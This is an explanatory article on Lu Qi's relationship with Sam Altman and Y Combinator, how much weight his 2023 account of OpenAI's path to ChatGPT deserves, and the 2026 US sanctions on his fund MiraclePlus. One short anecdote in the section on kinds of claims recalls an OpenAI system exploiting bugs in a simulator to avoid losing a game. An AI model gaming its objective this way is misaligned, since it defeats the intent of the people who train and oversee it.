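# Lu Qi on OpenAI and Sam Altman: the Y Combinator connection and what it shows

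## Lu Qi's ties to Sam Altman and Y Combinator

Lu Qi (Qi Lu in most English-language sources) is a Chinese-American software executive and investor who runs MiraclePlus (奇绩创坛), a Beijing firm that funds and coaches very young companies. He held senior posts at Yahoo, Microsoft and Baidu before Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, hired him in 2018 to build a Chinese branch of the American start-up accelerator Y Combinator (YC). After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lu became one of China's best-known commentators on the company, chiefly through a talk he gave in Shanghai in April 2023. How much weight his account deserves depends partly on what he was able to see while working for Altman.

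Born in Shanghai in 1961, Lu studied and taught computer science at Fudan University and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He joined Yahoo as an engineer in 1998 and left ten years later as executive vice president for search and advertising technology. According to the private-equity journal AVCJ, he was president of Microsoft's online services division from 2009 to 2013 and then executive vice president for applications and services until 2016. His best-known product there was the search engine Bing. SCMP's *Who is Lu Qi, head of Y Combinator’s new China arm?* repeats a remark by Udi Manber, a search executive at Google, who once called Lu "probably the best competition I can have". In January 2017 Lu joined the Chinese search company Baidu as group president and chief operating officer. He left on 18 May 2018, after 486 days, because for personal reasons he could no longer work full-time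 in China.

### Y Combinator, YC Research and the start of OpenAI

YC takes in start-ups in batches and gives each one money, advice and introductions in return for a small share of its equity. Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston and two partners started it in 2005 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Altman was in his second year at Stanford when his phone-location project, Loopt, joined the first batch of eight companies. He became a part-time partner at YC in 2011 and its president in 2014. He and Livingston discussed this history on The Social Radars, the podcast she hosts with the YC lawyer Carolynn Levy.

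In October 2015, Altman's *YC Research* (2015) announced a non-profit lab for work poorly suited to start-ups: research that has a very long horizon, asks very open-ended questions, or develops technology that no single company should own. Altman pledged $10 million of his own money and said the lab would begin with one group, which he expected to name within a month or two. That group was OpenAI, which Y Combinator's *OpenAI* (2015) introduced on 11 December 2015 as "the first group affiliated with YC Research".

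The founders had considered tying the lab more closely to YC. Altman first proposed it to Elon Musk in May 2015 as a project that YC might start. An undated draft announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, presents the lab as a YC group with YC's name. The draft names Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and lists Altman and Musk among the advisers and YC among donors who had together committed more than $100 million. On 20 November 2015, in an email to Altman that OpenAI later published, Musk argued that the lab should be independent of YC but have its support. The new name and the word "affiliated" both fit that advice, though they don't prove that Musk's email caused the change.

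### How long Lu and Altman have known each other

The fullest dated account of how Lu got to know Altman is *Former Baidu COO Lu Qi joins Y Combinator China as CEO* (2018), by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. TMTPost reports that Yahoo bought Paul Graham's company Viaweb, and that Lu worked with Graham after joining Yahoo in 1998. When Graham set up YC in 2005, Lu gave a talk at its first summer programme, and he got to know Altman on Graham's recommendation. TMTPost doesn't date that introduction, but Altman was in the programme that summer, so they could well have met then.

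The Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported in May 2026 that Lu and Altman have known each other for over 20 years. That would put their first meeting no later than the spring of 2006, which agrees with the earlier story and may derive from it. Both accounts come from journalists, and no description of the meeting in Lu's own words has been found.

Altman's statements are stronger evidence, though they don't go back as far. He announced the appointment in *YC China + Qi Lu* (August 2018), where he wrote that he had been trying to recruit Lu "for many years" and called him one of the most impressive technologists he knew. He also told Bloomberg, in a report Fortune ran as *Y Combinator Is Heading to China* (2018), that he first spoke to Lu about running the China programme before Lu joined Baidu. Lu joined Baidu in January 2017, so that conversation took place at least a year and a half before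 the hiring. David Chen, whose company Strikingly was the first Chinese team to go through YC, told TMTPost that Lu was on YC's "most wanted list".

When YC later parted with Lu, it called him an old friend and wrote that many of its people had known him "for decades". That is true of Graham, who had known Lu for about two decades by 2019, but it cannot be literally true of Altman, who was still in school when Lu and Graham worked together. Altman clearly knew Lu well enough by 2016 to offer him a large job. The two probably first met in 2005, but the evidence for that is weaker, and none of these accounts records how often they spoke between then and 2016.

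### What Lu did at YC, and whether it touched OpenAI

Lu took two posts in August 2018, the first as founding chief executive of YC China, which was to run a version of YC's programme adapted to Chinese founders. Fewer than 30 of YC's about 1,700 alumni companies were based in China at the time. Lu was to first find Chinese start-ups for the American programme, then build a local one and raise money in yuan. He was to split his time between the two countries. Eric Migicovsky, a YC partner, had already done preparatory work, and YC held its first official event in China at Tsinghua University on 19 May 2018, one day after Lu left Baidu.

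His second post was head of YC Research, for which Altman planned a new site in Seattle. Lu held both titles until at least January 2019, when Y Combinator's *Cindy Mi and Qi Lu Share Advice for Entrepreneurs Building Global Companies* (2019) still listed them.

The evidence suggests that Lu's second title did not put him in charge of OpenAI or of something above it, even though OpenAI had been the first group affiliated with YC Research. That evidence leaves a gap of some years. In February 2017, *2017 YC Annual Letter* (Altman, 2017) listed OpenAI as one of five YC Research groups, alongside projects on basic income, new ways for people to learn, new cities and universal healthcare. Altman explained that YC Research ran some groups internally and funded others as outside organisations, but he didn't say which of the two OpenAI was. No later listing from before Lu's appointment has turned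 up. In June 2020 YC added a note to its original announcement of the lab, saying that YC Research, by then renamed OpenResearch, and its projects were no longer affiliated with YC and had operated independently "for several years".

OpenAI was most likely running itself by the time Lu arrived in August 2018, since that date probably falls within the "several years" before June 2020, but no document gives the date its affiliation ended. Altman's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI, and neither the press coverage of Lu's hiring nor YC's later notices about him mention a role there. He headed a lab that had once included OpenAI as one of its groups, but there is no evidence that he ever held a position at OpenAI itself.

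Altman himself was the active link between YC and OpenAI. In January 2018, 20VC's *Sam Altman, Y Combinator President on What Makes Truly Great Leaders* (2018) introduced him as president of YC and co-chair of OpenAI, so the man who hired Lu was helping to lead both organisations that year. YC also has a financial interest in OpenAI. The technology writer Gruber (2026), citing an unnamed person who knows several investors, put its stake at about 0.6 percent, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through YC. But owning shares would not have shown anyone at YC how OpenAI's researchers worked.

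### The end of YC China

Altman left YC in 2019 to run OpenAI full-time. How he left became a public question in 2026, after a *New Yorker* investigation into his trustworthiness. According to Gruber's summary, Graham responded that YC had not forced Altman out and that he could have stayed if he had found another chief executive for OpenAI. Geoff Ralston, a former Yahoo executive, took over as president of YC in May 2019. Lu had been at YC for nine months by then, the longest he can have worked there under Altman.

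The branch did not last long after the change. Pandaily's *Y Combinator Suddenly Shuts Down Chinese Subsidiary YC China* reports Lu as saying that YC first formally proposed leaving China in early May. On 9 May, Y Combinator's *Applications for YC China Fall 2019 Are Open* (2019) invited founders to apply for the branch's first batch. If Lu's date is right, YC was recruiting for the programme and discussing its closure in the same month. More than 1,700 companies applied. Twenty-two presented to investors on 16 November, and YC announced the branch's closure five days later.

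YC and Lu explained the closure differently. Y Combinator (2019) attributed it to a change in leadership and a return to the strategy of supporting all start-ups, including foreign ones, from Silicon Valley. Chinese founders could still apply to the American programme. Lu emphasised "current global conditions", which he wrote called for an organisation "made in China, for China, and belonging to China", in a statement quoted in *VC Firm Y Combinator Pulls Out of China Amid Souring Investor Sentiment* (Yin, 2019).

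Lu also gave practical reasons in an interview with 36Kr, which Sun excerpted in English in *Ex-YC China head Lu Qi on spinning off Y Combinator’s Chinese arm*. YC's American programme required founders to spend time in the United States, which Lu thought impractical for most Chinese start-ups. He also thought a wholly local firm would be more efficient because it would not have to coordinate internationally. He said he did not regret the decision.

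The United States and China were in a trade war, and that September the Trump administration had considered curbs on American investment in China. AVCJ's *Y Combinator abandons China program* reports that many observers saw the exit as a response to these tensions, while YC described it as a strategic choice unrelated to the dispute. These explanations can all be partly true. A new president less attached to his predecessor's project would find it easier to drop when the politics worsened, and Lu, who wanted local control anyway, had reason to continue alone. None of the explanations involves OpenAI or a quarrel with Altman, and YC wrote that it would keep supporting and collaborating with Lu for years to come.

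### MiraclePlus

Lu turned the branch into MiraclePlus, which had the same team and much the same programme but its own capital and operations. A regulatory filing showed that the new firm's first fund had already raised $55 million by 11 November, ten days before YC announced the separation.

MiraclePlus runs a three-month programme twice a year and offers every start-up it admits the same deal of $300,000 for 7 percent of its equity. Lu borrowed the idea of a fixed offer from YC, which in 2018 paid $120,000 for the same 7 percent. These terms value a company entering MiraclePlus at about $4.3 million ($300,000 divided by 0.07), compared with about $1.7 million for one entering YC in 2018.

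In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus and three linked entities in a case about trade secrets taken from Google. The department said MiraclePlus had taken a stake in a Shanghai company connected with the former Google engineer at the centre of the case. MiraclePlus denied investing in the company and said it would seek to have the sanctions lifted.

### Four kinds of claim

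Lu's history with Altman gave him a better view of some matters than others, so it helps to sort his statements about OpenAI by how he could have known them.

Lu says YC first proposed leaving China in May 2019. This is a first-hand claim because he took part in the discussion, though he might misremember the month or tell the story to his own advantage.

In a *relayed claim*, the speaker passes on what a participant told them. On The Social Radars, for example, Carolynn Levy recalled Altman telling her about eight years earlier, around 2016, that a machine at OpenAI had learned to tilt the table when it was losing a game. She thought the game was air hockey and pictured a robot arm. Altman confirmed the gist, but said that it wasn't air hockey and that the system was a simulator in which programs found bugs to exploit.

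A *public-record claim* is one that anyone could have drawn from papers, posts or interviews available at the time. One example is the claim that OpenAI began as a group affiliated with YC Research. YC published this the day OpenAI launched, so the speaker's connections add nothing to the claim.

An *inference* is the speaker's own explanation or forecast, based on any of the other three. One example is Lu's prediction in November 2019 that losing the YC name would do MiraclePlus very little harm. The reliability of an inference depends on its premises and the speaker's judgement.

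Lu's jobs at YC qualified him to speak first-hand about YC China, YC Research in 2018 and 2019, and Altman as a recruiter and boss. They gave him no role at OpenAI, so a first-hand claim about its laboratory or decisions would need other support, such as a visit he could date. Levy's story shows that people at YC heard about OpenAI's work from Altman in ordinary conversation, and Lu was well placed to hear such things too and relay them later. He could read OpenAI's papers and draw inferences from them without working at YC, and his years running search engineering at Yahoo and Microsoft probably helped him more than YC did in drawing those inferences.

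Altman has described the early OpenAI as "a sleepy research lab", unsure what it would produce beyond papers. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after YC closed its Chinese branch, so anything Lu knew about how OpenAI made it did not come from either of his jobs at YC.

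## What Lu said about OpenAI's culture, strategy and path to ChatGPT

Chinese media published a transcript of Lu's Shanghai talk, which he gave on 22 April 2023, under the title "My large model worldview". (A large model, or 大模型, is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as the one behind ChatGPT.)

Lu's acquaintance with Altman could add to an account of OpenAI only what was not already public by then. A well-read outsider who had never met Altman could have explained nearly all of the technology to that audience, but much less of the culture.

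### The technical path to ChatGPT

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text. To train one, engineers feed it real text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to what actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers.

Prediction of this kind is closely related to compression. If a model gives the next symbol a probability of *p*, an ideal coding scheme can store that symbol in −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four, so a model that predicts a text better can also store it in less space. Good prediction seems to require some knowledge. To guess the end of "she dropped the glass and it", a program needs to have learned something about glass, or at least about how people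 write about it, though this argument isn't enough to tell which.

OpenAI's first striking result along these lines came in April 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. They found that a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. Fixing that unit at a positive or negative value made the network write happy or angry reviews to match. A simple classifier built on what the network had learned reached 91.8 percent accuracy on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, slightly better than the previous record.

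That network read text one character at a time and kept a running memory. In June 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, a design in which each position in a text can draw directly on the others. It suits graphics chips because they can process many positions at once during training. OpenAI used it for GPT-1 in 2018. The lecture slides *大语言模型概览* describe GPT-1's training task as predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model had 117 million parameters and was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then trained it a little further on each of 12 language tasks, and it set records on nine. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from eight million web pages. It could attempt many tasks with no extra training.

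The case for going much bigger became quantitative in January 2020. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over a text and so is lower for better predictions. With enough data and training, they found, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. With ten times the parameters, the loss falls to 10^−0.076, or about 84 percent, of what it was. That is a modest return, but a predictable one, and so OpenAI could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it. The formula doesn't predict which new abilities a lower loss will bring.

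*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. But it was awkward to use, because it continued the text it was given and did not reliably follow instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) dealt with that problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then used reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The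 contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

ChatGPT came out that November. In its announcement, OpenAI called it a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, with slight differences in data collection.

### What an outsider could have known by April 2023

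Suppose a speaker in Shanghai said that OpenAI bet on predicting the next word, found that larger models did it better, scaled up from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and then used human feedback to make the result usable. Each of these claims is on the public record, so someone who had read the papers but never met Altman could have made them. That reader could also have added a correction, because DeepMind researchers showed in March 2022 that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. With a similar amount of computing, a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, did better.

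The papers contain little about what OpenAI's leaders believed, but Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had begun to explain his own views publicly. He spoke to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, at a conference in March 2023. "I had a very strong belief that bigger is better," he said, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener*. The transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), which dates the conversation to 15 March, records his argument that a network which accurately predicts the next word in many different texts is learning a model of the world. Both ideas were therefore public more than a month before Lu spoke. Lu could still have heard them privately from Altman, but his audience could not have known whether he had.

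OpenAI was also open about this story. That September, Mark Chen, one of its researchers, gave a talk at a university in Taiwan. The notes published by ihower.tw (2023) include an introduction that lists much the same topics: compression, scaling laws, and the human feedback that turned GPT models into ChatGPT.

To show inside knowledge, a speaker would have needed a more specific detail, such as something OpenAI tried that failed. *奥特曼点名：他才是AI界最重要的研究者* (听雨, 2026), a profile of Alec Radford, the first author of the sentiment paper, includes one. Before using the Amazon reviews, Radford had trained a model on two billion Reddit comments, with little success. The 2017 paper doesn't mention this, and Steven Levy of *WIRED* reported it in September 2023, about five months after Lu's talk. If a speaker had told the story in April, that would be fair evidence that someone had relayed it.

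### Conviction and culture

The profile of Radford also describes how the early lab worked. Radford joined in 2016, aged 23 and without a doctorate, and thought the job felt a bit like graduate school. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, recalled that OpenAI's attitude after the Reddit failure was that Radford was very good and should do what he wanted. According to 听雨, Sutskever pushed him to move on from product reviews to larger and more varied text, and saw at once that the Transformer was what they had been waiting for. Radford said that in the work that followed, he made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years.

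This supports the idea that people at OpenAI shared a conviction, though a loose one. Sutskever had a strong view of what would work, Radford had the freedom to find out, and neither had a schedule leading to a chatbot. This fits Altman's description of early OpenAI as a sleepy research lab. However, people whose approach succeeded tend to remember being sure of it, so these recollections may overstate their conviction.

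The papers' author lists are better evidence because nobody can revise them afterwards. Sutskever is an author of the sentiment paper and of the papers on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which supports his reputation. Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), a public conversation dated four days after Lu's talk, introduces him as one of the architects of the GPT models. But he is not an author of the InstructGPT paper, which came largely from researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Altman is not an author of any of these papers. In August 2026, when an interviewer asked him which unsung contributor at OpenAI he most admired, he named Radford and called him perhaps the most important little-known researcher in the history of AI. An account of ChatGPT that credits Sutskever with the science and Altman with everything else therefore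 omits many people, most importantly Radford.

A shared belief in scale also did not keep OpenAI together. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and he and several colleagues founded the rival Anthropic in 2021. The founders included Jared Kaplan, first author on the scaling-laws paper, and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper. Anyone describing OpenAI as united in April 2023 could have known this.

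Seven months after Lu's talk, the split reached the top of the company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed Brockman as its chairman. Sutskever, a director, voted for the dismissal. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted what he had done. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back under a new board.

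The staff overwhelmingly backed Altman, and their letter can be read as proof of unity, but they also had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares. In March 2024 OpenAI published the findings of an outside review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board rather than to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

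Safety did figure in what came next. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and so did Jan Leike, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The two had led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Sutskever may still have agreed about scale in the years before ChatGPT, but all this is strong evidence that they did not agree about how to run the company.

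### Strategy and money

OpenAI only gradually became the company people often describe, one that put everything on a single bet. In its first years it also trained agents to play the video game Dota 2 and taught a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube, and it had closed its robotics team by 2021. In a 2025 talk at an event held by the venture firm Sequoia, published as Sequoia's *LIVE* (2025), Altman traces the company back to a research lab of 14 people. The accompanying summary stresses the ability to adapt tactics quickly as the technology and the market change, which fits this history better than a master plan does.

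Money pushed OpenAI to concentrate its efforts. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. It began selling access to its models in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. All of this was in the news, so outsiders could easily use it to explain OpenAI's success. 朱 and 刘 (2024), in *大型语言模型行业图谱*, a report from a finance research centre at Tsinghua University, credit ChatGPT's success to OpenAI's change of strategy, technical breakthroughs, heavy funding and computing power, among other factors. The list is reasonable, but it was inferred after the event and can't show which factors mattered most.

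Altman was also explaining himself in public. Ben Thompson mentions in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he interviewed Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer together in February 2023. Four days before Lu's talk, Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that Altman did not think ever-bigger language models were the future. Only a month earlier, Sutskever had said he believed in larger models.

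The two statements conflict less than they seem to if Altman meant the number of parameters rather than total computing power. OpenAI certainly kept seeking more computing power. In January 2025 it and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Still, a speaker who told an audience on 22 April that OpenAI simply meant to keep making its models larger would have been out of date.

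*奥特曼最新采访* (2026), 字母榜's Chinese digest of a podcast interview, reports Altman as saying that OpenAI's most important task is to build smarter models, run them efficiently and get them to many people, and that everything else will follow. He spends most of his time on research and computing power. According to the digest, he also defends releasing each generation early because OpenAI can then see where alignment and security fail in real use. He doesn't believe that a lab can solve those problems by cutting itself off from reality. This is both a safety argument and a product strategy, and Leike's complaint was about the balance between safety and product.

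In the same interview, Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business as soon as it came out in March 2023. It didn't, which he now attributes to the inertia of the economy, as people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. Altman got the timing wrong even though he knew more about OpenAI that spring than Lu could have, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts.

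## Why audiences in China trusted his account, and whether they should have

Lu gave his April 2023 talk to a small audience, but the transcript spread widely among Chinese technology workers. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and most of the research behind it was in English, so people wanted someone who could explain it. Several of China's best-known model companies also began that spring. Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search company Sogou, announced Baichuan in April. Yang Zhilin started Moonshot AI at about the same time, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, was assembling the team for what became 01.AI.

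Some people expected Lu to build a "Chinese OpenAI", but he did not found a model company in 2023 and continued to invest in other people's. In an interview that Y Combinator (2017) published on 15 November 2017, while he was still at Baidu, he had said that new research organisations resembling OpenAI would appear in China over time.

Journalists could introduce Lu as the man Altman had hired to run YC in China, or as a former senior executive of Microsoft and Baidu. It isn't clear which description won him more readers in 2023. The link with Altman was still newsworthy in May 2026, when 36Kr reported how long the two had known each other. But Lu's career is the better credential, because it consists of things he did himself. He told Y Combinator that he was managing about 3,000 people when he left Yahoo, and that Satya Nadella, now Microsoft's chief executive, had reported to him for two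 years.

### The argument from acquaintance

Anyone who trusts Lu on OpenAI because he knows Altman is relying on four premises:

1. Lu knew Altman well.
2. Knowing Altman gave him knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings.
3. That knowledge made his account better than the published record.
4. His forecasts and his advice to founders therefore deserved extra weight.

Each premise depends on the one before it, so doubts add up quickly. A listener who thought each of the four steps 80 percent likely, given the steps before it, should put the whole chain at about 41 percent (0.8⁴). Lu's advice might still have been good for reasons unrelated to Altman.

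The claim that Lu knew Altman well is mostly true, at least professionally, but they overlapped at YC for nine months at most, and it is not known how often they have talked since.

It is much harder to infer from this that Lu knew OpenAI's inner workings. During those nine months OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its profit-making arm, and Lu could easily have heard Altman discuss either. But GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT all came after YC closed its Chinese branch, ChatGPT by three years. The two men may well have kept in touch, but Altman had good reason to be discreet, because by then he was running a company with secrets to protect and Lu was running a Beijing fund that might back OpenAI's competitors.

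Lu could also have learned about OpenAI through Microsoft. In the 2017 interview he said he was still a personal adviser to Nadella and Bill Gates, and often saw them when he was in Seattle. By early 2023 Microsoft was building GPT-4 into Bing, Lu's old product. If he was still advising Nadella by then, he might have learned more from Microsoft than he had at YC. There is no evidence that he did, and Nadella also had information to keep confidential.

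Published sources already contained nearly all of the technical story by April 2023. Lu could still add to them by choosing what mattered, putting it in order and explaining it in Chinese to people who had no time to read the papers. To do this he had to read technical work closely, which he seems to have been able to do long before he worked for Altman. He told Y Combinator that at Yahoo he had required himself to be able to do the jobs of people two levels below him. When that became impossible, he studied a few core algorithms and systems in detail. He had stopped writing code by then but still read it, partly so that his staff could not mislead him.

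Audiences in China had good reason to trust Lu as an interpreter of OpenAI's papers, but less reason to treat him as a witness to what went on inside the company. His record helps in judging how much weight to give his forecasts.

### What Lu believed before he joined YC

Lu gave the 2017 interview nine months before Altman hired him. He was already calling AI "the next big wave", and he thought data gave China a structural advantage in it. He argued that even a million great engineers could not build a system that understands conversation by writing code alone, because the system has to learn from examples. He therefore expected data to become the main means of production, as land had been in the agricultural era, and he thought Chinese companies could obtain it more easily in some fields.

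The first half of this argument was right. In the second half, Lu did not anticipate ChatGPT, which OpenAI built largely on text from the open web. Computing power turned out to be at least as scarce as data, and China had no advantage in it. Lu also didn't mention training a network to predict the next word, although the Amazon review paper was seven months old and the Transformer paper five. This is hardly a failing, since OpenAI itself hadn't yet settled on language models, but it suggests that Altman, who had been courting Lu since before Lu joined Baidu, hadn't told him where OpenAI was heading.

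Lu was more perceptive about research culture. He said the best researchers are driven by curiosity and imagination, and that those who think about fame and money don't see as far. He cited OpenAI and DeepMind as examples of groundbreaking work, and expected Chinese organisations to take five to ten years to reach that level. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab founded in 2023, released its R1 model in January 2025 and came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. That was a little over seven years after the interview, within the range Lu had predicted. Lu already admired OpenAI's culture before he had any job at YC, so his praise of it in 2023 may not have drawn on anything he learned there.

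He also predicted that within three to five years China would be using self-driving vehicles in more forms and on a larger scale than anywhere else. By the end of 2022 Baidu was reporting more than half a million robotaxi rides a quarter, so the comparison with other countries is defensible. But many of those cars still carried safety staff, and the service covered only parts of certain cities. When Lu made the forecast, he was in charge of Baidu's AI strategy, including its self-driving platform, and had an obvious interest in being optimistic.

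### What MiraclePlus invested in

The early choices of Lu's fund show no sign that he had learned from Altman that large language models were about to transform the industry. Thirty start-ups presented at the first demo day under the MiraclePlus name in November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper. Most worked in fields such as chips, sensors, life sciences, energy and satellites. By June 2023 MiraclePlus had backed 258 projects, of which 25, or just under 10 percent, were in AI and large language models.

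The portfolio then changed quickly. In the spring 2023 batch, 39 of 60 companies, or 65 percent, worked on large models, and a year later the share was 81 percent. The June total of 25 can't include that batch's 39 companies under the same definition. It probably describes the portfolio before this change, though a narrower definition of AI could also explain the gap. The shares also depend on who applied. After ChatGPT, founders everywhere were applying with large-model projects, so even a fund with no preference for them would have seen its share rise, though perhaps not to 81 percent.

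MiraclePlus was not an early backer of any of the six best-known Chinese model start-ups: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. In December 2023 the magazine *China Entrepreneur* quoted an anonymous source who said that Lu had lacked confidence in AI and entered too late. The source may have had a grievance, and it is easy to call someone late once the winners are known. The claim that Lu lacked confidence in AI also fits badly with the 2017 interview. It would be fairer to say that he had believed in AI for years but put little of his fund's money into language models until ChatGPT had shown that they worked.

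The size of the funding rounds may explain Lu's absence from the leading model start-ups. They raised $50 million to $200 million in a round, and a fund that writes cheques of $300,000 could hardly lead one. Founders such as Wang and Lee also didn't need an accelerator's coaching. These reasons account well for his absence from the companies that started in 2023, but less well for Zhipu and MiniMax. Those date from 2019 and 2021, when fewer people believed in language models and an investor with early knowledge would have had the most to gain. Even then, their founders may have wanted more money than Lu's fixed offer provided, so his absence is only modest evidence against him, though it is certainly not evidence that he had inside knowledge.

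Lu did better with robotics, which he forecast would be the next field to take off after language models. MiraclePlus invested early in robotics companies, including AgiBot, a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots founded in 2023, which showed that Lu believed his forecast. But he did not need information from Altman to make it. Before Lu's talk, the press had already reported that Tesla showed a humanoid prototype in September 2022 and that OpenAI's own start-up fund led a $23.5 million investment in the Norwegian robot maker 1X in March 2023.

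### Lu's interest as an investor

Lu was recruiting founders while he was explaining OpenAI to them. That gave him a motive to stress urgency, because people who believe a historic opportunity is closing are more likely to leave their jobs and apply for funding.

His interests also differed from those of any one founder. At $300,000 each, a batch of 60 companies costs $18 million. If one became worth $1 billion and MiraclePlus still had its 7 percent, the stake would be worth $70 million, nearly four times the cost of the whole batch, even if the other 59 failed. Later investors would normally dilute the stake, so the real return would be lower. The fund can therefore benefit from telling people to start a company now, even if that is bad advice for most of those who follow it.

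None of this makes his account of OpenAI false. He had no obvious reason to misdescribe how GPT-3 worked, and listeners could check what he said against the papers. He also had a reputation to protect, since his business depends on founders recommending it to other founders twice a year. The motive matters most for his forecasts of how fast things would move and how soon a founder had to act, because nobody could check those at the time. Listeners should have discounted them somewhat, as they would any investor's forecasts.

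### The sanctions of October 2026

The US sanctions of 19 October 2026 cover MiraclePlus's management company, two of its yuan funds, an affiliated partnership and Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Linwei Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan in 2023 while he was a Google engineer. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Ding is appealing his conviction.

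The State Department's grounds, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), are that Ding cited his experience with Google's internal technology when he applied to the MiraclePlus programme, and that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. The department also said that MiraclePlus gave him a platform to present the company. MiraclePlus denied the investment in a statement that TMTPost carried on 20 October, and said that no one had contacted it beforehand.

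The evidence on the investment is mixed. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), notes that China's company register lists Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder and records no change since the company's founding. But the American court file contains an investment agreement dated 20 November 2023, under which MiraclePlus's second yuan fund was to pay 5.026 million yuan for 7 percent. That was about $700,000 at the time, more than twice the firm's reported standard investment. One possibility Huxiu raises is that the parties signed the agreement but never completed it, which would reconcile the two records and make the denial literally true.

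Huxiu also asks how an agreement signed in November 2023 could have supported a theft that began in May 2022. Ding uploaded the files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, but China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, after the date on the agreement, which weakens the objection. The commentary's argument about knowledge is stronger. The American law lets the government sanction those who gave significant support to a theft without showing that they knew about it, so the listing doesn't establish that anyone at MiraclePlus knew what Ding had done.

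*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), freezes any property the listed entities have under American jurisdiction and bans nearly all transactions with them. Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain existing dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The list doesn't include Lu himself or, according to Huxiu, the firm's dollar fund, though Huxiu expects American investors and banks to be wary of that fund too. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures". No report of a change to the listing had appeared by early December.

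In 2017 Lu described a technology industry resting on two pillars, the United States and China, and he spent much of his career moving between them. The sanctions make that much harder, and American companies now have a legal reason to avoid his firm. But the sanctions have no bearing on whether his 2023 account of OpenAI was true. He gave the talk seven months before the date on the Zhisuan agreement, and the case concerns Google's trade secrets, not anything he said about OpenAI.
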